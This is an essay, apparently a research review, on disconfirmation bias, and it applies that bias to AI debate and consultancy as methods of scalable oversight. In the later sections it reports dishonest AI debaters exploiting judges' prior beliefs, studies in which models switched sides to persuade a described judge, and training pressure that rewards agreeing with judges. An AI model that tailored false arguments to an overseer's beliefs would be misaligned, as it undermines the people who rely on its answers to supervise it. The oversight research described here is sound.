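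The calculation above avoids this objection because the reader can also revise her trust in the earlier source. Suppose she starts at 50%. A supporting report takes her to 78% and leaves her trust in its source at 70%. When a second source contradicts it, she returns to 50%, and her trust in each source is now 56%. She would end up in the same place if the reports came in the opposite order. Order would matter only if she lowered her trust in the second source without reconsidering the first, which is probably what many people do.

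The calculation also depends on the 90% being justified. If the reader's evidence supported only 50%, a contrary report should have lowered her belief to 22% and left her trust in the source unchanged. Starting from 90%, she would instead end up at 72% and trust the source less without good reason.

There is reason to suspect that many strong opinions are like this. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people choose whom to trust rather than passively absorbing information and then forming an outlook, so what they have already heard is not a neutral baseline for judging what comes next. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) retells an example about the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard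 rejected it, so he could have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university. If he had later used that opinion to discount arguments from Harvard, he would have been relying partly on where he happened to study.

### Real flaws from a one-sided search

Kelly's own defense, which does not rely on discounting, is that people who look harder at opposing arguments find real flaws in them. He argues that a real flaw is a good reason to reject an argument, no matter who finds it or why they were looking.

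Kelly gives two versions of a conversation in which Socrates tries to persuade Cebes that the soul is immortal. In one, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and he stops listening. Kelly calls this dogmatism and thinks it is nearly always unreasonable, though he allows that Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his proofs that nothing moves, even though they couldn't say what was wrong with them. In the other, Cebes' suspicion leads him to examine the argument more closely, and he discovers that a key word changes its meaning halfway through. He would have missed this if he had started out neutral. But he rejects the argument because of the change of meaning, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality had pointed it out.

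Kelly makes the same point about wishes. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to refute arguments that nobody has knowledge or free will. It would have been a mistake to let this wish make him overrate his objections, but any real flaw he found would still count fully against the argument.

The defense also covers the alternative explanations that people think up for unwelcome results. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighboring state without it. A supporter takes this as a sign that executions deter murder. An opponent looks for another cause and perhaps finds that the neighbor has a much younger population. Because she now knows of a plausible alternative, the lower murder rate gives her less reason to believe in deterrence than it gives the supporter. Kelly's key premise is that the strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends on which other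 explanations a person is aware of. He compares this with Darwin's theory, which weakened the case for a divine designer simply by offering another explanation of why organisms suit their surroundings.

Scientists likewise spend a lot of time on results that conflict with accepted theory and little on finding new explanations for results that fit it. Kelly doubts that this is unreasonable, so he hesitates to condemn the same habit in ordinary people. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes him to be committed to the view that selective scrutiny is a rational practice. But Kelly separates the practice from the beliefs it produces. How long to spend on an argument is a practical question, which may depend on whether you have a plane to catch, but how confident to be afterwards depends on your evidence.

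The defense is weakest at that second point, as Kelly accepts. If I hear about Leopold only from someone who passes on the bad stories and holds back the good ones, I can reasonably think badly of him until I learn what my informant is doing, and then I have to correct for it. A person who searches only opposing arguments for faults is in a similar position, because their own searching has made their evidence one-sided. Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it has probably favored.

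An invented example shows how large the correction can be. A reader has ten studies on each side of a question, and half on each side have a serious flaw. She finds four out of five flaws when she looks hard and one out of five when she reads casually.

| | Opposing studies | Agreeable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies read | 10 | 10 |
| Seriously flawed | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws she finds | 4 | 1 |
| Studies left standing | 6 | 9 |
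| Left standing and actually sound | 5 | 5 |

Every flaw she found was real, yet the evidence now seems to favor her side by nine to six when it is evenly balanced. She can correct this without rereading anything if she remembers which studies she searched hard for flaws. A study that passed a hard search is sound five times out of six, while one she read casually is sound only five times out of nine. An opposing argument in which she looked for faults and found none therefore deserves more weight than an agreeable argument she accepted on first reading. A reader who forgets that the search was one-sided will give more weight to the agreeable argument.

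Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, defend a related habit, choosing sources that lean toward one's own view. In their model, a person consults one source and then picks between two hypotheses, aiming to be wrong as rarely as possible. The best source is neutral for someone who considers both hypotheses equally likely, and it leans further toward the favored hypothesis as the person becomes surer. This result relies on the mathematics of quantum probability, which drops the usual assumption that one can assign joint probabilities to what different sources report. The result is about choosing a source, so it doesn't support scrutinizing opposing arguments more closely after reading both sides.

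### When fair readers move apart

In Kelly's account, the views of people who read the same studies move further apart because the readers come to know different objections and explanations. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that views can also diverge without any difference in scrutiny. Two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

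This can happen only if some further factor affects what the evidence means and the two people expect different things about that factor. If they agree on how likely each result would be under each hypothesis, they must both shift their beliefs in the same direction, however much they disagreed at the start.

Jern and colleagues apply this to the 1979 experiment by making two assumptions. Students may have thought that researchers tend to find what they expect to find, and each side may have thought that most researchers disagreed with them. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty believes researchers are biased against deterrence. To use made-up numbers, she expects half of all studies to find deterrence if executions deter, and only 5% to find it if they don't. A study that finds deterrence is then ten times as likely if executions deter. A study that finds none is only about twice as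 likely if they don't, since biased researchers would often report that anyway. If she was 80% sure that executions deter, reading one study of each kind should make her about 95% sure. An opponent who starts at 20% and believes researchers are equally biased in favor of deterrence should drop to about 5%.

Both have reasoned correctly from what they assumed, but they can't both be right about the researchers. Lord and his colleagues didn't measure what the students thought about researchers, so this shows only that fair-minded students could have produced the result. Similarly, in Noor and Yang's model, people on opposite sides can both become surer after the same mixed pair of reports only if their ideas about what an untrustworthy source does vary with their beliefs. A reader who thinks bad sources merely guess never becomes surer in this way. According to *Persistent Disagreement and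 Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ideally rational people can move further apart even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

Standard Bayesian reasoning still rules out expecting that reading will, on average, make you surer. The reader in the original example gets a supporting report about 72% of the time and goes to 97%, and a contrary one about 28% of the time and goes to 72%, so her average confidence stays at 90%. The same applies to the supporter who distrusts researchers, since she would lose confidence if both studies found no deterrence. If she can tell beforehand that she will probably become more confident whatever she reads, she is making a mistake somewhere.

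Dorst thinks people can very often tell which way reading something will shift their views. He had a book by Steven Pinker and one by Thomas Piketty on his shelf, and knew that Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's less optimistic. He therefore thinks the existing Bayesian defenses don't explain the kind of polarization that matters most, and he proposes a different defense.

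Dorst's example is a word puzzle that asks whether any word fits the gap between FR and L. If you think of "frail", you know the answer. If nothing comes to mind, there may be no word or you may have missed it, and Dorst says you should stay near 50% confident that there is one. Suppose that half of such puzzles have a solution and you find it half the time. In a quarter of cases, your confidence rises to 100%. If it falls only to 45% in the rest, it averages about 59%, although you began at 50% and knew that searching would have this effect. You could expect each search to make you more accurate, but after a hundred of them you would be confident that most of the puzzles had solutions.

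Dorst argues that checking opposing arguments for flaws can be a sensible way to seek the truth if your beliefs make flaws easier to recognize in those arguments than in ones you agree with. Finding a flaw gives you clear evidence, while failing to find one leaves you unsure what to think. Even so, a long series of such checks will push you steadily toward your own side.

The main disagreement is over how confident you should be when you find nothing. With these numbers, someone who knew how often she missed words would lower her confidence to 33%, and her confidence would average 50%, as the standard theory requires. Dorst's key premise is that people can reasonably be unsure how to respond to their own evidence, so they needn't drop that far. This seems right for a single hard argument. It is less convincing for someone who has argued about the death penalty for twenty years and had plenty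 of chances to learn that she usually finds something wrong with the other side's studies. Once she can predict how her confidence will drift, Kelly's advice to correct for it applies to her too.

### Telling belief from motive

All these defenses concern what people believe, whereas many researchers explain disconfirmation bias by what people want. In most experiments the two go together. A typical supporter of the death penalty thinks that executions deter murder and would also like that to be true, so an unwelcome study conflicts with both the belief and the wish. Randomly assigning people to agreeable or disagreeable studies doesn't separate the two, because a study that fits the belief typically fits the wish as well. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticized the standard designs on these grounds in 2020, and Hutmacher and colleagues call the problem "observational equivalence", meaning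 that the rival explanations predict the same results.

In the worked example, the reader had no preference, yet she trusted the contrary source less. So a gap in ratings, the main finding of most of these studies, isn't enough to show that anyone was defending a cherished view. Experiments that made a claim threatening to a randomly chosen group, such as the one about early death among monks and rabbis, provide somewhat better evidence. But most people expect to live a long time, so the threatening claim was also surprising.

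In one experiment, Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the effects of beliefs and preferences by asking people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the method of an invented study, but only some of them knew what it had found. Hutmacher and colleagues report that both beliefs and preferences contributed to the bias. Measuring the two separately may not be enough to separate their effects, however, since people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works.

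Another approach is to give people evidence to which there is only one correct response. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe a version by Michael Thaler. He asked people for a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message, which might be true or false, saying that the answer was higher or lower. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message should have changed their trust in its source, just as the reader who started at 50% kept her trust at 70% after one report. But people trusted messages more when they pointed toward what they wanted to believe. This is good evidence that wishes affect trust, though few real arguments are as simple as these messages.

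Lilley and Wheaton compared how people react to the same information when it is presented as fact and as a hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavorable. Prior beliefs should affect both cases equally, so the difference probably arises because people have less reason to resist a hypothetical.

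Little and Nunnari's own method is to vary when people acquire the motive. The order of two pieces of information makes no difference to a rational reader once she has both. But a reader who wants her party to be right may dismiss the reasons against a proposal as she reads them if she already knows that her party backs it. If she finds out only afterwards, she has already read the reasons without that motive to dismiss them.

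In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real state ballot proposals, such as a plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show endorsements from either party. People saw the endorsements before or after a reason for or against the proposal.

People showed all the usual signs of bias. They rated reasons that fitted their earlier view about 10 points higher out of 100, and their own party's endorsement affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. But learning about the endorsement first changed neither their final opinions nor what they remembered. They may simply have believed, rightly or wrongly, that their party tends to support good policies, and people can believe that without wanting it to be true.

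In the second experiment, the researchers left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The researchers also asked for opinions after each piece of information, and about half of the extra difference had built up while people were still reading. In a planned memory test, people remembered the helpful information only slightly better, and that difference could have been chance.

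These results suggest that having to argue a side biases people's reading more than belonging to one does. The method can't detect a wish that shaped people's opinions before the experiment, though, and that is probably how wishes affect long-held views on abortion or the death penalty. People also tend to remember the first and last things they read, which can produce order effects without any motive. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the endorsement or the assigned side at the beginning or the end.

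Even if we could perfectly separate belief from motive, that would not settle whether unequal scrutiny is rational. Hutmacher and colleagues describe people as applying either a standard that lets them weigh new evidence against what they already know or one that requires them to judge a study by its method, whatever it found. The researchers consider the choice between these standards a question of values that experiments can't answer.

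The two standards conflict less if we separate the faults a reader can see from those she can't. A surprising result is a good reason to suspect hidden problems, such as an unlucky sample or invented data. But it is no reason to judge a method she can see, such as comparing ten pairs of states, more harshly than she would have if the result had been the opposite.

### Reversing the conclusion

Readers can check an objection by asking whether they would have noticed the same flaw if the argument had reached the opposite conclusion. For example, one study compared ten pairs of neighboring states and found more murders in the states with the death penalty. A death penalty supporter might object that ten other pairs could have given a different result. She can ask whether she would have thought of this if the same ten pairs had shown fewer murders in the states with the death penalty.

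If she would have raised the same objection had the study supported her view, she can give it full weight. If not, the flaw is still real, as Kelly says, but she should look for it in the studies on her own side before comparing the two sides. Some objections would make no sense if the result were reversed. If she objects that executions obviously deter murder, she is only repeating the belief she started with, which she has already taken into account.

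Failing this test doesn't prove that the physicist was unreasonable. She was right to spend her time taking apart the argument for a free-energy machine, even though she might well have missed a similar error in the design of an ordinary motor. But she would be wrong to assume that the motor's design had no errors because she hadn't noticed any.

People may also answer the question too generously, since it is easy to imagine being fair. It is safer to judge a study's method before seeing its result, as some of Celniker and Ditto's participants had to, or to check whether the same objection applies to a study whose conclusion one likes.

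## When the judge already agrees with the dishonest debater

Most experiments so far used arguments that were not tailored to the reader. Debaters in an AI debate are rewarded for persuading the judge, so they have good reason to find out what she already believes. If she looks for faults only in arguments she dislikes, a dishonest debater can mislead her more easily by taking her side.

### How debate and consultancy work

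Developers often train an AI system by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for high ratings. This breaks down when the raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system point out what the rater would miss. Their game works like this:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
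2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One side's win is the other's loss, so in training each system learns whatever wins debates.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but she can follow both. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, in which a beginner can't judge the moves but can see from the final score who won.

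The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training should push both debaters toward it. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis to test. In their one experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Having two AI agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike that classifier, a human judge often has an opinion about the question before the debate starts.

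Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a protocol from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge decides whether to believe the expert, and nobody else looks for faults in the argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran both protocols with human judges who had strong views on COVID-19. Each protocol lasted three rounds, and judges could question the AI systems.

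Most experiments also assign the debaters' sides, so that one debater is honest and the other dishonest. In the original proposal, each debater chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, describe the ideal judge as someone who has no leaning either way and doesn't know which answer the AI system favors. They doubt that real judges will be like this. Someone hired to evaluate an AI system may assume it is very capable because someone is paying to have it evaluated. That assumption can lead the judge to expect its answers to be right, even when the judge knows nothing about the subject.

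### The same judge on two different days

Suppose the question is whether emergency rooms are busier at full moon, and the true answer is no. The dishonest debater cites a hospital that counted 9% more patients on full-moon nights. The honest debater replies that the hospital counted only three full moons, two of which fell on weekends, when emergency rooms are busy anyway.

A judge who thinks the moon has no effect immediately doubts the hospital's figure. She may think of the weekends herself, and if she doesn't, she readily accepts the honest debater's reply. She reaches the right verdict even though she scrutinizes the two sides unequally. But the honest debater could probably have won with a worse argument, so training with this judge would reward true answers without rewarding good reasons for them.

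Another judge used to work as a nurse and remembers some terrible full-moon nights. The 9% fits her memories, and she needs little evidence for a conclusion she likes, so she accepts it without checking further. The reply about weekends contradicts her, so she looks for flaws in it. Perhaps the hospital had extra staff at weekends and turned fewer patients away, she thinks, or perhaps three full moons are enough if the difference is large. She ends up with several objections to the honest debater and none to the dishonest one.

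Both judges behaved the same way, and their verdicts differed because of what they believed beforehand. Disconfirmation bias therefore tends to leave judges about as accurate as their prior beliefs were. That is a problem for debate, which is supposed to help people judge questions they would get wrong on their own.

### Which case is worth checking

A model with invented numbers shows how much it matters which side's case the judge checks. The judge is 80% sure of one answer, and when she feels this sure, she is right 80% of the time. She knows that only the false side's case contains a flaw. Each time she checks that case, she has a 50% chance of finding the flaw.

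In 1,000 such debates, she starts out favoring the true answer in 800 and the false one in 200. This is how often she gives the right verdict:

| What she checks | Debates where she favored the true answer (800) | Debates where she favored the false answer (200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| The uncongenial case, once | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| The congenial case, once | 800 | 100 | 90% |
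| The uncongenial case, three times | 700 | 200 | 90% |
| The congenial case, three times | 800 | 175 | 97.5% |

Checking the uncongenial case once cannot improve the judge's accuracy, because neither result should change her verdict. If she finds a flaw, it confirms the verdict she was already going to give. If she finds none, she should still keep that verdict, because she missed a flaw in 400 such debates and there was none to find in only 200. A flaw in the congenial case would change her verdict immediately, so checking that case could improve her accuracy.

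She is still more likely to find a flaw in the case she disagrees with, because that case is the false one 80% of the time. That is why looking there feels sensible, and why the physicist was right to look for the error in the free-energy machine. But her job is to reach the right verdict, not to find as many flaws as she can. If she has time for only a few checks, she should use them on the case she is less inclined to check.

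Checking the uncongenial case three times helps only if the judge draws the right conclusion from finding nothing. Among the debates where she finds nothing, she has missed a flaw in 100 and the case is sound in 200, so she should switch sides. A judge who still believes there must be a flaw stays at 80%. Even a judge who switches when she should needs five checks of the uncongenial case to match three of the congenial one.

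Checking the congenial case would help her more even if she weren't right 80% of the time. If she were right only half the time when she felt this sure, one check of the congenial case would raise her accuracy to 75%, while one check of the uncongenial case would leave it at 50%.

So far the judge has objected only to real flaws. Suppose instead that each check of a sound case has a 30% chance of producing an objection that seems good to her but isn't. After three checks, the chance that a sound uncongenial case has drawn at least one such objection is 0.66 (1 minus 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while the chance that a flawed case has drawn a real one is 0.875. Finding an objection should therefore raise her confidence in her own answer only from 80% to about 84%. If she takes every objection for a real flaw, she will be certain of her answer in 831 of the 1,000 debates, and wrong in 131 of them.

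Spurious objections also make checking one's own side less useful. If the judge checks the side she agrees with once and gives up her answer whenever she thinks of an objection, she will catch 100 false answers but abandon 240 true ones. She will be right in only 660 debates, fewer than if she had checked nothing. The checks are useful only if she can tell real flaws from spurious ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds a formal protocol in which a person accepts a single AI system's claim only if it passes a series of checks. The protocol's guarantees depend on a similar pair of error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. In the invented model, people may also choose what to check based on what they believe.

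### Can the honest debater do the checking instead?

Supporters of debate can reply that the judge doesn't need to look for flaws in the case she already agrees with, because the honest debater will do it for her. The honest debater thought of the weekends, so the nurse only has to recognize the flaw once the debater points it out, which is much easier than finding it herself. If the debaters are evenly matched, the honest debater should also be able to answer spurious objections to its own case.

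This is an advantage over consultancy, where a judge who agrees with a dishonest consultant may never hear an objection. The results with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy did not raise it.

A rebuttal of something the judge believes is itself an argument she disagrees with. She will look for faults in it, as the nurse did, and will sometimes see faults that aren't there. She can't fix this by accepting every rebuttal, because the dishonest debater makes them too.

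In the model, the judge favors the false answer in 200 debates, where she reads a true rebuttal of it, and the true answer in the other 800, where she reads a false rebuttal. Suppose she changes her verdict whenever she can find no fault in the rebuttal. Her verdicts become more accurate overall only if a true rebuttal is more than four times as likely as a false one to survive her scrutiny, because she reads four times as many false ones. A judge who was 90% sure would need a ratio of more than nine to one, while a judge with no leaning would need only a ratio above one to one.

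With three checks of each rebuttal and the same error rates as before, 69 of the 200 true rebuttals survive (34%) and 100 of the 800 false ones (12.5%). True rebuttals are less than three times as likely to survive as false ones, so she would be right 77% of the time if she followed the surviving rebuttals and 80% if she ignored them all. If she never raised a spurious objection, all 200 true rebuttals would survive and she would be right 90% of the time. So even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the difference may be too small for this judge to benefit from following the rebuttals.

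Changing a judge's mind a little is also not enough, because a debate ends in a verdict. The conspiracy believers who argued with an AI system lost confidence on average, but most would presumably still have called their theory true. A judge like them would still vote for the dishonest debater. Training could partly avoid this problem by basing rewards on the judge's stated confidence, so that debaters are rewarded for partly changing the judge's mind.

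The honest debater can probably do best by narrowing the argument to something the judge's opinion doesn't affect. The nurse may dispute whether three full moons are enough, but she can look at a calendar and see that two of them fell on a weekend. Debate is meant to narrow disagreements like this. But Irving and colleagues noticed that debate can fail if the honest debater's argument depends on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. The nurse might accept the dates and still reject the premise that emergency rooms are busier at weekends.

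In a section of their paper titled "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", they asked whether any reply could convince a judge if the first debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. They expected good debaters to learn to influence judges' biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise. They suggested remedies such as taking majority votes or training the judges.

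Rhetoric can shift verdicts even when both sides argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the verdicts of 369 judges moved 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used tricks such as jargon and padding. The researchers kept the opponent's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the tricks. They did not test confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone.

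### What Irving and Askell worried about

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that AI researchers would need to study judges as carefully as debaters. They wrote that if a judge has too much confirmation bias, and so accepts misleading evidence and then resists arguments showing why it is wrong, the best debater might be quite malicious.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes debate as an amplifier. With debate, a biased judge could reach better verdicts than she would alone if she is willing to adjust when someone reveals her bias, and worse ones if she enjoys having it confirmed. This suggests that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. The paper presents this only as an intuition, and allows that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

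The ratio in the model behaves somewhat like such a threshold. If a judge's scrutiny lets true rebuttals through often enough, she gains from following them. Otherwise, she would do better to ignore the debate. But the required ratio depends on how sure she was beforehand, so the same person could judge one question well and another badly.

Because AI systems in 2019 couldn't yet hold real debates, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. They had tried this informally with a game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it to a judge who could see only one or two pixels. The honest player usually won. They warned that this result might not carry over to AI, since people find it hard to lie fluently.

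Their attempt at a debate between experts went worse. The question came from theoretical computer science, a subject the judge knew little about. Even the layperson who was present during the debate believed the dishonest expert, having misunderstood the question. The honest expert could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking and never did. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

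This was a misunderstanding, but the same thing could happen with prior beliefs. An honest debater who doesn't know that the judge once worked as a nurse won't think to explain that bad nights are easier to remember when the moon is full. Telling both debaters what the judge believes would help the honest one, but it would also show the dishonest one which falsehoods she will accept.

### Debaters that choose the judge's side

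In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems this information and let them choose what to argue. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their own answers, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently across rewordings.

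The researchers then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. They described the judge as a person likely to disagree with the model. If a model had put duty ahead of revenge, for instance, the judge might be a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

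The study doesn't show that switching works. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates without seeing the description of the judge, and it was told to be objective. There were no human judges, and without correct answers nobody could say which debater was dishonest. The debaters were also following the researchers' instructions to persuade.

Switching sides may even make a debater less likely to win. All four models won more often when they argued for the answer they had given on their own, which Carro and her colleagues take as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments, it preferred those in which a model had argued against its own answer, and judged them clearer and more relevant. It is unclear which result better predicts how a human judge would decide.

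Still, how often this happens depends on how the sides are chosen. If researchers assign them at random, the judge starts out agreeing with a dishonest debater only when she happens to be wrong. If debaters can choose their sides and know what the judge believes, they may take the false side mainly on questions where she is wrong. Both might even argue for the same false answer, since the original rules allow it. The judge would then hear no objection to that answer, and the debate would be no better than a consultancy with two consultants.

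Training could strengthen this tendency without any intention to deceive. A debater that wins more often by agreeing with judges will learn to agree with them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that training pressure on AI systems that do safety research would leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch, including mistakes the reviewers already believe.

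### What safety arguments assume about human error

Some researchers want to use debate as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One of its main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

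Judges don't have to be right every time, because Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many debates. They worry only about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. A shared prior belief produces systematic errors. If each of three judges has an independent 40% chance of being right, their majority will be right only 35% of the time, and adding more judges makes it worse. Irving and Askell had made the same point, that majority votes make slightly good judgment better and slightly bad judgment worse.

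The safety case therefore has to show that systematic error stays below some limit. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but note that the results may not carry over to other subjects. On other questions, researchers could look for known biases, but judges may also have unknown ones. It is also unclear what the limit should be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

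They restrict their example to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less biased about these. This probably removes much of the passion found in arguments about the death penalty, but researchers still have opinions about which methods work, and most of a field can share a mistaken one. In their plan, a model that imitates human judges would decide the debates. If it imitates them well, it will copy their mistaken beliefs too.

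The mathematical work on debate mostly does not address this problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, either shows that her argument would fail if a few of them were wrong, or picks one for further debate. A human judges the last small claim directly. In their example, Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers on a question support her, when fewer than half do. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie if he picks at random one of the papers she says support her.

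The proof treats the human's answer about that paper as the standard of truth. Li and colleagues report that all earlier theory also modeled human judgment as a black box that returns answers. The ban on fragile arguments gives some protection against scattered mistakes. But a judge who strongly favors Alice's conclusion may find every paper on her side convincing, so Bob gains nothing by picking another one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which describes an earlier protocol, leaves systematic errors in human input to future work.

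*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at UK AISI, proposes debate rules that allow for such errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, and Alice can win only if her argument still holds afterward. She therefore can't rest it on a few points that the judge is wrong about. In principle, this helps when the judge agrees with a dishonest Alice, as long as Bob can tell where the judge is mistaken.

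The difficulty is deciding which questions the share refers to. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, trained debaters could steer their arguments so that much of what reaches the judge comes from that 1%, and the limit on ordinary errors would offer little protection. Readers of the post also asked how anyone could measure the share without known answers to compare with. One reply suggested increasing the allowance until debates stopped producing useful work, then lowering it a little. That would show how many overruled answers the method can tolerate, but not how often the judges are wrong.

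## Experiments in which people judged AI arguments

Most experiments on AI debate avoid questions on which the judge already has an opinion. In many of them, the judge answers questions about a story that only the debaters can read. A few recent experiments instead recruited people who already leaned toward an answer, or gave them a reason to lean toward one. These experiments show how often judges drop a wrong answer when an honest AI system argues against it, and how often they keep one when a dishonest AI system agrees with them.

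### Believers and skeptics judge claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the US and picked 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19. The other half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each session went like this:

1. The judge read a claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. She said whether it was true or false and how sure she was, from 0 to 100.
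2. She took part in a consultancy session or a debate. The AI systems could quote real web pages, including misinformation sites, but the judge could not look at the pages herself.
3. After each of three rounds, the judge wrote a short reply.
4. She answered again, said how sure she was, and explained her decision.

OpenAI's GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the arguments to 70.1% afterwards with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

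The ten-point gap at the end probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy. The judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of the 68 back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges had more practice and were probably more careful. Accuracy before the arguments was about the same in both, but that doesn't rule out a difference in how well the judges evaluated arguments, because the researchers selected people for how they handled AI arguments, not for what they knew.

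According to the published paper's abstract, debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to an appendix in one version, only AI judges saw the climate claims, so it is unclear how much of the climate evidence comes from people. All the figures for human judges given here concern COVID-19.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among skeptics. The gain was larger for mainstream judges because they had done worse than the skeptics with a consultant, while the two groups did about equally well with debates. But both the difference between the groups in the consultancy sessions (p = 0.11) and its apparent narrowing in the debates (p = 0.13) could have been due to chance.

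These group labels are also a poor guide to which arguments fit a judge's existing views, because many of the claims had little to do with what separates skeptics from everyone else. One such claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. A judge's first answer on each claim is a better guide.

### A consultant who agrees, and one who doesn't

Sorting the consultancy sessions by the judge's first answer and the consultant's assigned answer gives four cases:

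| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge ended on the consultant's side | Judge ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 81% | 19% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 51% | 49% |

(The first row follows from the other three and the overall accuracy, so its 90% is approximate.)

The case in the second row matters most for AI oversight. When a dishonest consultant agreed with a judge who was already wrong, the judge stayed wrong about four times in five. We would expect this if people do little checking of arguments they agree with, but also if judges simply trusted the consultant or kept their first answer out of habit.

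The bottom two rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that people resist arguments they disagree with. Judges had just committed to an answer, but they gave it up in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. Even the dishonest consultant changed the minds of over half of the judges who had started with the right answer.

One reason may be that the judges knew few counterarguments. A supporter of the death penalty can remember plenty of objections to the other side, but someone who guessed that a claim about antibodies was false probably knows none, and is facing a fluent opponent that quotes sources. The yes-or-no verdict also matters, because a judge who is 55% sure needs only a small push to change sides, whereas most of the conspiracy believers who argued with an AI system started out too sure to cross the midpoint.

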